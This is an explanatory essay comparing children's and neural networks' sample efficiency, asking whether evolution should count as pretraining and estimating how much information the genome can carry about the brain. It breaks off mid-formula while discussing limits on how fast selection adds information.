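# Should evolution count as pretraining when children and neural networks are compared?

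## What does it mean to say that children learn from less data than networks?

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Children do remarkably well by this measure. They acquire a first language from the talk around them, and a person who has seen one example of an unfamiliar written character can usually recognize another. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all present AI, tend to need far more examples, and many researchers infer that networks lack some ingredient of human learning. An objection almost as old as the field is that some 500 million years of vertebrate evolution have already shaped the child's brain, so perhaps the comparison should count evolution as a first, very long round of training.

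### The size of the gap

Language is the usual example. By about age 12, an English-speaking child has taken in roughly 100 million words. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) and *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) both use this estimate, and the latter also gives a figure of about 10 million words for the first two to five years.

A large language model is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word, or symbol. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 33 trillion tokens of training data for the larger of its two models. Thinking Machines, another AI company, used 45 trillion for its 2026 model Inkling, though that total includes images, audio and video. The largest training sets that developers openly documented in 2026 therefore contained about 40 trillion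 tokens. Companies that keep their models private may use more, and even downloadable models don't always come with an adequate statement of data size. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) found such a statement for 23 of 27 releases whose developers let anyone download the model but give limited access to the materials behind it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, converts tokens to words at 0.75 words per token. At that rate, 40 trillion tokens come to 30 trillion words, or the language input of 300,000 childhoods.

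The ratio of 300,000 does not measure how much more sample-efficient a child is, because sample efficiency compares the data that two learners need for the same skill, and the skills here differ. A 2026 model can write software and answer specialist questions in many sciences, which few 12-year-olds can do. Developers also keep training models past the level of a child. Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, while a child's intake has presumably stayed about the same, so the ratio partly measures how much text developers could collect.

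Words are also only part of what a child takes in. In *A critique of pure learning*, which argues that the genome encodes most animal behavior, Zador (2019) points out that an infant receives a large amount of sensory input, though very little of it is labeled. He compares children with networks by counting labels, using a visual question-answering system that engineers trained on more than 10 million question-answer pairs. A child who asked one question every second, without sleeping, would need almost four months to collect as many.

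A cleaner test gives children and networks the same amount of data and compares their skill. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual contest for language models with small training sets, does roughly this. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) cap the training text at 100 million words, which they describe as a human-sized amount, and at 10 million in a smaller track. The match with childhood is loose, because only about 28 million words of the organizers' own 100-million-word collection are child-directed speech, and much of the rest comes from film subtitles, children's books and a simplified Wikipedia. Entrants may also train on the text about ten times, although the organizers acknowledge that children get no such repetition. Even so, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) observe in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that language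 models trained on this much text have much less impressive linguistic abilities than those trained on trillions of words. The gap between children and networks is therefore real, but the figure of 300,000 is a poor guide to its size.

### What a learner starts with

A neural network consists of simple units joined by links. Each link has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next, and researchers often compare weights with the strengths of synapses in a brain. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs come closer to the right ones. It does not change the architecture, which is the plan of which parts exist and how they may connect. If every one of N units may connect to every other, the network has about N² weights, so a thousand units have about a million. The number of weights is separate from the amount of training data, and people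 call a model "large" because of either. Kimi (2026), for instance, gives 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights) for its K3 model and 975 billion for Inkling.

Training from scratch means training a network whose weights start at random values. Pretraining is a first, general round of training that produces the starting weights for later learning. The same run can be both, as when Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of pretraining data. After pretraining, a language model can often learn a new task from a few examples that a user types in. The same network therefore looks very inefficient or very quick to learn, depending on whether its pretraining data are counted. Anyone who measures a child's data must also choose where to start counting, and the figure of 100 million words counts from birth.

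A good starting point can save data because data alone never settle what a learner should conclude. Zador illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural next number is 10, which is what a straight line through the four points predicts. A polynomial of degree 4, a curve with five adjustable coefficients, can pass through the same four points and predict 42. One way to see how is to write the curve as

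f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4).

The second term is zero at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so every value of c fits the four numbers perfectly. At x = 5 the second term equals 24c, so the formula gives 10 when c is 0, 42 when c is 4/3, and any other number with a suitable c.

Something other than the data has to favor 10. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well, such as a preference for straight lines. A prior is an inductive bias expressed as the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data. Suppose a learner gives the line a probability of 99 percent and the curve that leads to 42 a probability of 1 percent. Both hypotheses predict the first four numbers exactly, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still 99 to 1 after the learner sees them, and its confidence in 10 comes entirely from the prior.

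The bias also affects how much data the learner needs. A learner that considers only straight lines can make a definite prediction after two numbers, because two points determine a line, while one that considers all polynomials up to degree 4 needs five. But if the sequence continues with 42, the learner that considers only lines will never fit it, however many numbers it sees.

### The inference to a missing ingredient

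The sceptical argument about networks has a simple form:

1. People reach a given level of skill from far less data than present networks need.
2. The difference lies in how people learn.
3. So present networks lack an ingredient that people have.

In this debate, a "missing ingredient" is a learning mechanism or built-in structure, inferred from the gap in sample efficiency, that people have and current networks lack.

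The appeal to evolution attacks the second premise. Its proponents can accept that a child hears 100 million words and that networks do worse on the same amount. They deny that the child's way of learning has to be the explanation, since a better starting point would have the same effect. The two learners of the number sequence show how this can happen. Both follow the same procedure, which is to find a curve that passes through the points. One succeeds after two numbers and the other after five, and an observer who knew only those totals might credit the faster learner with a superior method. In fact it merely began with fewer curves to choose from. (Someone who counted the experience of a child's ancestors as part of the child's own data would be disputing the first premise as well, and would owe an account of how to do the counting.)

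This is a good objection to the version of the argument in which the missing ingredient is a better learning rule, but it is much weaker against the broader version. If evolution equipped the brain with structure that makes language or vision easy to learn, and networks have no equivalent, then networks still lack something, and it may be as hard to supply as a better learning rule. Griffiths and colleagues make the broader argument when they take language models' need for so much data as evidence that the models lack human-like inductive biases. That could be true even if evolution supplied all of those biases. To reject their conclusion, a defender of present networks must also claim that ordinary pretraining can give a network a starting point as good as the one a child inherits, and most of the disagreement is about this claim.

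### The objection from Turing to Lake and colleagues

Alan Turing raised the connection with evolution in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He suspected that it would be easier to build a child machine and educate it than to simulate an adult mind directly. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) recall his picture of the child's mind as a notebook with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets", which rewards and punishments would help to fill. They link this picture to the behaviorism of his day and see it as a forerunner of the view that a network can learn almost everything from the statistics of its input. But Turing also gave inheritance a role. He compared the structure of the child machine with hereditary material, and the judgment of the experimenter who picks the better machines with natural selection. He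 thus distinguished what a learner inherits from what it learns before there was a gap in sample efficiency to explain.

Lake and colleagues wrote shortly after deep learning had produced networks that play Atari games from only the pixels and the score. One of their examples is Frostbite, in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. They describe how a person quickly works out the rules through a series of small discoveries: jumping on a floe changes its color, changing the color adds a piece to the igloo, birds take points away, and fish add them. They argue that people can do this because they build causal models of the world, and that networks of the time mostly did not.

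The paper reports colleagues' objection that such comparisons are unfair, because people learning a new game have already played other games for many hours, and people learning a new written character have read and written thousands of others. A network with the same background might generalize as well as they do. Transfer learning, in which a network carries over what it learned on one task to another, was already based on this idea, and the early results were promising. Some advocates of deep learning counted evolution too. They argued that if researchers are trying to capture the equivalent of humanity's collective evolutionary experience, then the human side of the comparison includes a "truly immense" pretraining phase, and it is no surprise that an untrained network falls behind.

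Lake and colleagues agree that people have a much richer starting point than networks on most new tasks, and say that this was their point all along. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. Lake and colleagues call such capacities "start-up software" and take no firm position on whether they come from genes or early experience. Either way, they argue, these capacities make rapid learning possible, and most deep learning models did not have them. This is a strong answer to the charge of unfairness, because the broader conclusion does not depend on where the capacities came from. But anyone who accepts this answer can no longer treat the speed of human learning, by itself, as evidence of a better learning rule.

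Lake and colleagues then consider the claim that more training would close the gap. They reply that practice on many related tasks might not be enough, because people transfer what they know through representations with the right structure, which capture causes and can be taken apart and recombined. Evolution could produce a brain with such representations through millions of years of variation in structure, with innumerable dead ends. Training a network only adjusts weights inside an architecture that someone has already chosen. They suggest that it may be unfeasible to reach the same result this way from scratch "regardless of how much training data are available". At the time, human researchers did most of the searching among architectures. Lake and colleagues see promise in automating this search, and mention the alternative of building infant-like knowledge into a network by hand.

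Advocates of scale replied that nobody had yet tried large enough datasets, rich enough tasks and enough computing power. Lake and colleagues sympathized with the hope that scale would be enough and thought it deserved further exploration, but were not sure it was realistic. Neither side had a decisive experiment, so both were conjecturing about whether weight changes in a fixed architecture could produce the right representations.

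Later work gives somewhat more support to the advocates of scale. The 2025 article by Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, reports that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. Pretraining can lead a network to infer a rule from a few examples or to recombine familiar parts in new ways, which many researchers had thought would require explicit symbolic machinery. So gradual changes to weights can build at least part of a rich starting point. But large language models acquired theirs from trillions of words written by people, which were not available to evolution and are not available to any infant.

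## How could evolution be counted in the comparison?

Counting evolution on the child's side of the comparison requires deciding which part of a network's history it corresponds to. People learn inside two nested loops. The outer loop is evolution, which runs across generations as individuals that leave more offspring pass on more of their genes. The inner loop is learning within one lifetime. A network's history has at least three stages. Designers choose its architecture, a long pretraining run sets its weights, and the network is then used, usually with its weights fixed. Researchers disagree about how to match these stages to the two loops. Their proposals can be compared by what the outer loop passes on, what signal shapes it, and how much information gets through.

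### Pretraining as a crude evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, called pretraining a "crappy evolution" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). His example is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has had no time to learn this by trial and error, so he concludes that evolution built the ability in. Engineers don't know how to run evolution, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. This also produces a system with much built-in knowledge and intelligence, from which other kinds of training can start. Karpathy doesn't think the two processes are alike in detail, so he is wary of comparisons with animals and prefers to call language models ghosts or spirits.

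*Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) had already described evolution as the source of a pretrained model, with natural selection as the signal that corrected the model over millions of years. The paper adds that this inheritance limits what an animal can learn, so scientists who train laboratory animals have to fit each task to the species. Hernandez-Garcia asks whether it is fair to claim that people learn from a few examples if the brain comes pretrained in this sense.

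Patel objected that evolution gives people an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining gives a network the knowledge itself. The weights of a finished model are in effect its brain, he argued, while a sperm and an egg contain no brain, and DNA cannot hold the strength of every synapse. Karpathy largely agreed. He replied that pretraining stores facts and, separately, builds general procedures inside the network, including the ones that let a model pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. He suspects that models rely too heavily on factual knowledge, so he would like to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" of procedures.

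This reply preserves part of the analogy, but only the procedures a network learns in pretraining correspond to an inheritance. Nobody knows what share of the 40 trillion tokens goes into building those procedures and what share into memorizing facts, so it would be wrong to treat evolution as offsetting all of pretraining.

### Evolution as the designer

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, compares evolution with the engineers who choose an architecture, a learning rule and a reward function (the formula that scores a system's behavior during training). Learning during life then corresponds to training a network from random initial weights. His essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities) illustrates the two levels with a program that learns to play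 Pac-Man. An inner algorithm turns the pixels into moves, and an outer algorithm edits the inner one to make it play better. Natural selection edited the brain in a similar way, but the brain can also learn by itself.

Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and cerebellum are learning systems that begin life without any pretraining. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate reflexes and drives, which he would not call knowledge. In his view, a brainstem with a vomiting reflex knows when to vomit only in the sense that a thermostat knows when to turn on the heat.

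A network's design can greatly reduce the data it needs, even without pretrained weights. A convolutional network applies the same small group of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about edges in one corner also works in the others. A fully connected network has separate weights for each position. After training on the same pictures, the two networks are very different, but engineers wouldn't call the choice of convolution pretraining, because both started with random weights. Zador cites convolution as the kind of constraint that evolution would produce in an animal.

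Of all the proposals, this one fits the size of the genome best, because a design can be shorter than a full set of weights. It has more trouble explaining the newborn zebra, which seems to need rather specific wiring to run. Whether circuits outside the learning parts of the brain can account for that is an empirical question. The proposal also helps defenders of present networks less than they might hope. If childhood corresponds to pretraining, then comparing a child's 100 million words with a network's trillions of tokens compares two learners that both start untrained, which seems fair. On this view, the child needs less data because evolution gave it a better design.

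### Gradient descent as evolution

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts their weights. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* assigns all of this training to the outer loop. In this view, a network's own learning happens afterwards, when a user gives it text to work with. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model adapts to its context, the text it can take into account at once, while its weights stay the same.

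Buckman's main reason is that gradient descent looks unlike human learning. It needs a large dataset even for one new skill, and training on that skill can abruptly wipe out another, which does not happen to people. In-context learning works from an explanation or a handful of examples and deals with new information as it arrives. Evolution, by contrast, is slow and can lose old abilities. A reader of the essay gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe underwater. Evolution and gradient descent are also linked mathematically. Under certain assumptions, natural selection moves the average value of a trait in the direction that most increases fitness, much as gradient descent moves weights in the direction that most reduces error.

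A forum post, *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, draws an odd conclusion from the same idea. It argues that a chatbot "knows" from its training that Lincoln was a US president in the way that a child knows to pull back from a hot oven. In the ordinary human sense, according to the post, the chatbot knows only what the user has said about Lincoln in the current conversation. The post's author later withdrew most of the argument after a long exchange with readers.

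One of those readers raised the central difficulty for this proposal, which is that the proportions in people and networks are reversed. The human genome is small, and the brain that experience shapes is enormous. The reader estimated that 99.9 percent of the information in human synapses comes from experience. That figure is too confident, because short rules of growth can lay down a lot of wiring, and chance adds more. But a network does have the opposite proportions, with almost all of its information inherited from training and very little learned afterwards. Patel's example is Llama 3, an older model from Meta with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion tokens of training data. At 16 bits a weight, it holds about 1.1 trillion bits, nearly 200 times the most that a human genome could hold. A conversation of a million tokens adds perhaps 4 million bits to that.

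Buckman concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and that a model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn. Another reader answered that the essential part of a model is probably much smaller than its full set of weights. That may be true, but more than 99 percent of Llama's weights would have to be unnecessary for the rest to fit into a genome.

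### Training as both loops at once

Zador argues that animals function well soon after birth mainly because their genomes contain rules for wiring a brain already suited to its tasks. He sees no need to explain this with an undiscovered learning algorithm. He bases his case partly on competition between species. Suppose one species has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while another has 50 percent and needs a month of learning to catch up. If both end at the same level, the first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it leads to a higher final level, for instance because the surroundings change too fast for genes to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the groves are.

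Zador points out that in AI, "learning" covers any process that extracts regularities from data and puts them into a network's weights. Evolution also extracts regularities, with the number of offspring as its reward signal. For a network that starts with random weights, training has to provide what a child gets from both evolution and experience. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be just as accurate, or just as inaccurate, as "supervised learning", the usual name for training on examples with the right answers attached.

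Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has a similar view. He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that pretraining is meant to fill the role of both childhood and evolution, though it differs greatly from each. He thought evolution might have an advantage, and described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever suspects that evolution hard-coded emotions that let people judge how well they are doing long before they know the final result. He was not sure that pretraining could supply an equivalent.

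In *Dario Amodei* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel that pretraining falls somewhere between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He pointed out that language models start with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain regions are already connected to particular inputs and outputs. Patel then asked why companies work so hard to teach models particular office programs if a trained model can learn efficiently on the job. Amodei replied that they train on many tasks to get general ability, just as earlier models began to generalize once their training text was broad enough. Patel's question is still a good one, because if training is partly like evolution, its inefficiency is excusable, but the finished model should then be able to learn an unfamiliar program about as quickly as a new employee.

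If training counts as both evolution and learning, the comparison starts in the right place, because random weights contain no inheritance. But a network that moves on to a second task usually keeps most or all of its weights, while an animal can pass on only what fits into its genome. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and argues that it may favor general wiring rules, which are more likely to work on new problems. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex, for instance, have quite similar wiring. If he is right, a single continuous training run lacks a useful pressure to compress what the network has learned.

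### Evolution as learning to learn

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it learns the next one better. Zador mentions the parallel with evolution, and Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, works it out mathematically. Let θ₀ be a brain's starting weights and A its learning rule, which adjusts the weights slightly after each experience. The inner loop applies A repeatedly during one life, while the outer loop changes θ₀ and A from one life to the next.

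Grimmer's model animal is a young bird that has to identify N predators, one after another. Each generation meets a different set of predators, so the birds can't simply inherit the answers. A bird that fails to identify a predator dies with probability ε. If f₁ is its probability of failing at the first encounter, f₂ at the second, and so on, its probability of surviving childhood is

F = (1 − εf₁)(1 − εf₂) ⋯ (1 − εf_N).

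The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per encounter:

log F = log(1 − εf₁) + log(1 − εf₂) + ⋯ + log(1 − εf_N).

Every encounter matters, so selection favors birds that learn quickly over birds that reach the same skill slowly. If ε is 1 percent and two birds become equally good, but one makes 10 mistakes while learning and the other makes 50, the fast learner survives with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, and the slow learner with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. Machine-learning researchers had already proposed a sum of this form, called MAML++, as a goal for training networks to learn well.

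The second half of the argument concerns how a population changes. If φ is the average genotype in one generation and σ² measures how much individuals vary around it, then the average in the next generation is

φ + σ²∇log F(φ) + noise,

where ∇log F(φ) points in the direction in which log F rises fastest. Apart from the noise, this is a step of gradient descent turned upside down, since it climbs toward higher fitness where training descends toward lower error. Grimmer then splits the gradient into two parts. One contains the effects of genes on the starting weights, and the other contains their effects on the learning rule. Which part dominates depends on the environment.

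This result is attractive because it makes Karpathy's starting state and Byrnes's learning rule two possible products of the same process. The model also uses the right signal, survival and reproduction. But it is very simple. Its birds reproduce asexually, their genes vary continuously, and their brains have a fixed architecture. More importantly for the comparison with networks, the derivation doesn't limit how much of θ₀ the genes can specify. A real genome's limited size restricts how much evolution can pass on as ready-made weights.

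### From a ratio of 300,000 to a ratio below 1

The simplest way to count is to ignore evolution, which produces the ratio of 300,000 and gives the child its inheritance for free.

One way to count evolution is to add only the information that the genome transmits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. English text carries very roughly 4 bits of information per token, so 6 billion bits are equivalent to about 1.5 billion tokens. Adding the 133 million tokens that a child hears brings the total to about 1.6 billion, and the ratio falls to about 25,000.

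The exchange rate is only illustrative. No fixed rate can be correct, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and the right bit of prior knowledge can save far more data than one bit of text contains. The answer also changes greatly with the rate. Patel calculates that Llama 3 kept about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training. At that rate, the genome's 6 billion bits would be equivalent to about 86 billion tokens, and the ratio would be about 470.

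Counting all the experience of the child's ancestors changes the ratio much more. Grimmer imagines a chain of parents and children over the past 100,000 years that hears 20,000 words a day. That adds up to 730 billion words, or almost a trillion tokens, and lowers the ratio to about 40. Grimmer calls it a remarkable coincidence that language models succeeded just as their training data reached this scale. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens. But datasets have kept growing, and the largest now far exceed the chain's total.

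Counting a whole population closes the gap that a single line of descent leaves. Over the same 100,000 years, a steady population of about 40 people would hear as much as the largest models read, and 10,000 people would hear about 240 times as much. Zador counts quadrillions of individuals over hundreds of millions of years. Even if each contributed only one token's worth of experience, the total would be many times 40 trillion tokens.

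These totals greatly overstate what a child receives. Hearing words does not change a person's genes, so ancestors' experience affected what children inherited only by influencing who survived and had children. At 25 years per generation, Grimmer's chain has 4,000 generations, so natural selection had about 4,000 occasions to act along it. Gradient descent, by contrast, gets a correction from every token. For the argument about a missing ingredient, it makes more sense to count what the genome transmits, because that is all a newborn has from evolution to learn with.

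Anyone who counts ancestral experience for children should also count the search that produced a network's design. A reader of *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* compared evolution with "grad student descent", a joking name for the trial and error by which researchers improve their designs. Hernandez-Garcia likewise stresses how much repeated hand design went into the success of deep learning. The design passed on to the network is tiny. Another reader put the code for an architecture at some kilobytes, which is negligible next to 40 trillion tokens. But the search for that design included many failed experiments, and all of them should count if ancestors who died young do. Nobody seems to have totalled what the search used. The network also benefits from human evolution, because people with evolved brains wrote its training text, and this complicates the comparison further.

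Buckman proposes counting only the data a network receives after pretraining, which is whatever is in its context. A context of a million tokens is less than 1 percent of what a child hears by the age of 12, so on this count the network appears to need less data than the child. But this compares a trained network with an untrained child. An adult would be a fairer comparison, since an adult can also learn a new card game from a short explanation. The count is useful for measuring how well a finished model learns something new, but not how much data it takes to produce such a model.

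Grimmer criticizes the BabyLM Challenge because its limit of 100 million words applies to all training, which rules out any simulated evolution. He would allow huge amounts of data in the outer loop, restrict only the inner loop to the amount a child receives, and test the system on languages new to it. This would better test whether a good inheritance can explain fast learning. But the organizers would also have to limit how much the outer loop may pass on to the inner loop. Otherwise someone could enter an ordinary large language model and describe its pretraining as evolution.

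### Holding the starting points equal

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a way around the problem of exchange rates in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, an organization that runs tests based on his work, still uses the definition. It has four terms besides skill itself:

- The scope is the range of tasks on which the system is to be judged.
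- Priors are what the system already has that helps with a task before it starts to practice.
- Experience is the relevant information that it gains from practice.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what practice would prepare a learner for.

Leaving out some weights and averages, a system's score on one task is

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

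Under Chollet's measure, a system that reaches the same skill on the same task as another, with half as much prior knowledge and experience in total, scores twice as high. Evolution and pretraining both count as priors, so the score accounts for what each learner starts with. Chollet measures priors by how much they shorten the description of a solution to the task. Genes for liver enzymes therefore add nothing to a child's priors for grammar, although a count of all the bits in the genome would include them.

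But these quantities involve the length of the shortest possible program for a solution, which no general procedure can compute. In practice, Chollet tries to make the priors equal instead. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus consists of colored-grid puzzles whose rules the solver must infer from a few examples. He designed them to require only priors close to those he takes to be innate in people, such as ideas of objects, number and simple geometry. If two solvers have these priors and see the same examples, a difference in their results should come from how efficiently they learn. ARC Prize warns that developers can use unlimited priors or training data to give a system skill, which hides how well it generalizes.

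*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about such definitions, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence. That doubt matters little here, because the comparison is about sample efficiency. A more serious difficulty is that puzzles can limit the priors a solver needs, but not the priors it has. A language model takes the test after training on trillions of tokens, and a person takes it after years of looking at pictures, counting things and solving other puzzles. To hold inherited priors equal, we would have to know which of a person's abilities existed before any of that experience.

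## How much information can the genome carry about the brain?

The human genome has 3 billion letters, or bases, and each can hold 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Everyone inherits a copy from each parent, but the two are so alike that the second adds little. The amount of information about the brain is certainly lower, because much of the genome makes no detectable difference to survival, and much of the rest has little to do with the brain.

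### How much of the genome matters

Biologists estimate the useful share of the genome by comparing species. If a change at some position is harmful, its carriers leave fewer offspring, so the position tends to stay the same for millions of years. Harmless changes accumulate at the rate expected by chance. A position that has changed less than this is under constraint.

The Zoonomia project is the largest comparison of this kind among mammals. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and used old repeated sequences, which presumably have no function, to estimate how much change chance alone would produce. They concluded that at least 332 million human bases, or 10.7 percent of the genome, are under constraint. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary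 lens*, points out that this is a third more than the 253 million bases that Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) found in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. At 2 bits each, 332 million bases hold 664 million bits, or 83 megabytes.

This figure could be too high or too low. A constrained base usually carries less than 2 bits, because other sequences would often have worked as well. In DNA that codes for proteins, for instance, three bases specify one building block of the protein, and the third base can often change without affecting the protein. Christmas and colleagues found constraint at 74 percent of the coding positions where every change alters the protein, but at only 18.5 percent of those where no change does.

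However, a comparison across all mammals can miss DNA that acquired its function recently. Ponting cites an estimate that about half of the constrained DNA in placental mammals is specific to particular lineages. Comparing only our closer relatives doesn't solve this, because they have had less time to diverge, which makes constraint harder to detect. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports constraint at 3.1 percent of human bases across primates, compared with 7.1 percent across the 240 mammals at the same statistical threshold.

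Selection can also store information so thinly that no single position shows it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define genetic information by how far selection shifts the probable outcomes of evolution away from what chance would produce. If ψ is the probability of each outcome with selection and φ its probability without, the information is

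D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. Suppose that chance alone would make each of the four bases equally likely at some position. If selection always produces the same base there, D is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If selection merely raises the probability of one base from 25 to 40 percent and lowers the others to 20 percent each, D is about 0.08 bits. In one of the paper's simulations, 1,000 positions held about 0.09 bits each. A biologist who examined any one of them would hardly have noticed selection, but together they held 88 bits. DNA without detectable constraint may therefore contain a good deal of information. So 83 megabytes is a reasonable working figure, but only 750 megabytes is a strict limit.

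Nobody seems to have a comparable figure for the brain's share, and it would be hard to define one, because the same DNA often helps to build several organs. The most strongly constrained genes in the Zoonomia data include those that process RNA, carry signals between the cells of an embryo, and lay out the body. Brains and kidneys both need these genes. If half of the constrained DNA bears on the brain, the total is about 40 megabytes, and if a tenth does, it is about 8 megabytes. This uncertainty is large, but it is small compared with the size of the brain's wiring.

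### Brains, worms, models and languages

Zador estimates how much information a complete wiring list would take. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ synapses. To say which neuron a synapse leads to, the list must pick one of 10¹¹, and this takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The whole list therefore comes to

10¹⁴ synapses × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

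That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold if every base served the brain, and more than 5 million times the working figure for constrained DNA. Zador notes that the estimate leaves out synapse strengths, which would add a few bits per synapse. In another respect the estimate is too high, because neurons connect mostly to others nearby. But even if each synapse had only 10,000 possible targets, it would need about 13 bits, and the full list would be more than 200,000 times what the whole genome could hold.

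The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome large enough to list every connection between its neurons. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a table recording whether each pair of neurons is connected takes 302², or about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome has about 100 million bases, so it can hold 200 million bits, more than 2,000 times as much as the table. A human genome is only about 30 times longer than the worm's, but a human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons, so the genome is too small to hold a list of the brain's connections.

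The weights of a large language model are also far too big to fit in the human genome. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 10 terabytes, or about 13,000 times the genome's capacity.

Knowledge of a language takes up much less information. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language by working out how many bits it takes to pick the right answer from the plausible alternatives. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits. Almost all of this is word meanings, which they treat as positions in a 300-dimensional space. At 1 bit per dimension, 40,000 words and idioms need 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, their frequencies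 80,000, and syntax only about 700. The figures are deliberately rough, and the total could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

| Item | Bits | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome, all bases | 6 × 10⁹ | 750 MB |
| Human genome, constrained bases | 6.6 × 10⁸ | 83 MB |
| List of all synapses in a human brain | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 460 TB |
| Weights of a model with 5 trillion parameters | 8 × 10¹³ | 10 TB |
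| An adult's knowledge of English | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 1.5 MB |
| *C. elegans* genome | 2 × 10⁸ | 25 MB |
| *C. elegans* connection table | 9 × 10⁴ | 11 KB |

A genome has room for many times what an adult knows about a language. No child inherits English, though. Even if people were born with all 40,000 meanings and only had to match them to words, there would be 40,000! possible matchings, and Mollica and Piantadosi calculate that picking the right one takes about 550,000 bits. But capacity alone can't rule out an innate grammar. The figure of 700 bits depends on which alternatives Mollica and Piantadosi count as plausible, and a genome might need many more bits to build a circuit that prefers the right ones. Even a thousand times as many bits would take up only about a tenth of a percent of its constrained DNA.

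### How fast selection can add information

A genome with room for information does not necessarily contain it. Selection has to put it there, and selection works only through differences in who reproduces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, once tried to calculate the resulting limit. In the example that Yudkowsky (2007) gives in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, of whom 2 survive to reproduce. Selection has narrowed 16 possibilities to 2, which is the same as halving them three times, so it has supplied at most 3 bits. In general, if a fraction s of the offspring survives, the limit is

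log₂(1/s) bits per generation.

Yudkowsky put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit. Many mammals have enough young for a higher limit, but many of those young die for reasons unrelated to their genes. He also assumed that the limit applies to the whole species, so all the useful mutations in circulation would have to share that single bit.

This reasoning has respectable origins. Hledík and colleagues trace it to Motoo Kimura, who in 1961 treated natural selection as a process that accumulates genetic information, and to R. P. Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* of 1995. Both concluded that information can't accumulate faster than the "cost" of selection, which is a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. Hledík and colleagues express the cost as

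C = Σ x w log₂ w,

where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If a fraction s of individuals does all the breeding, and they breed equally, then w is 1/s for them and 0 for the rest. The sum becomes s × (1/s) × log₂(1/s), which is log₂(1/s) again.

But Hledík and colleagues prove that the general limit is much higher. In a population of N individuals, the information can grow by as much as

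k × N × C bits per generation,

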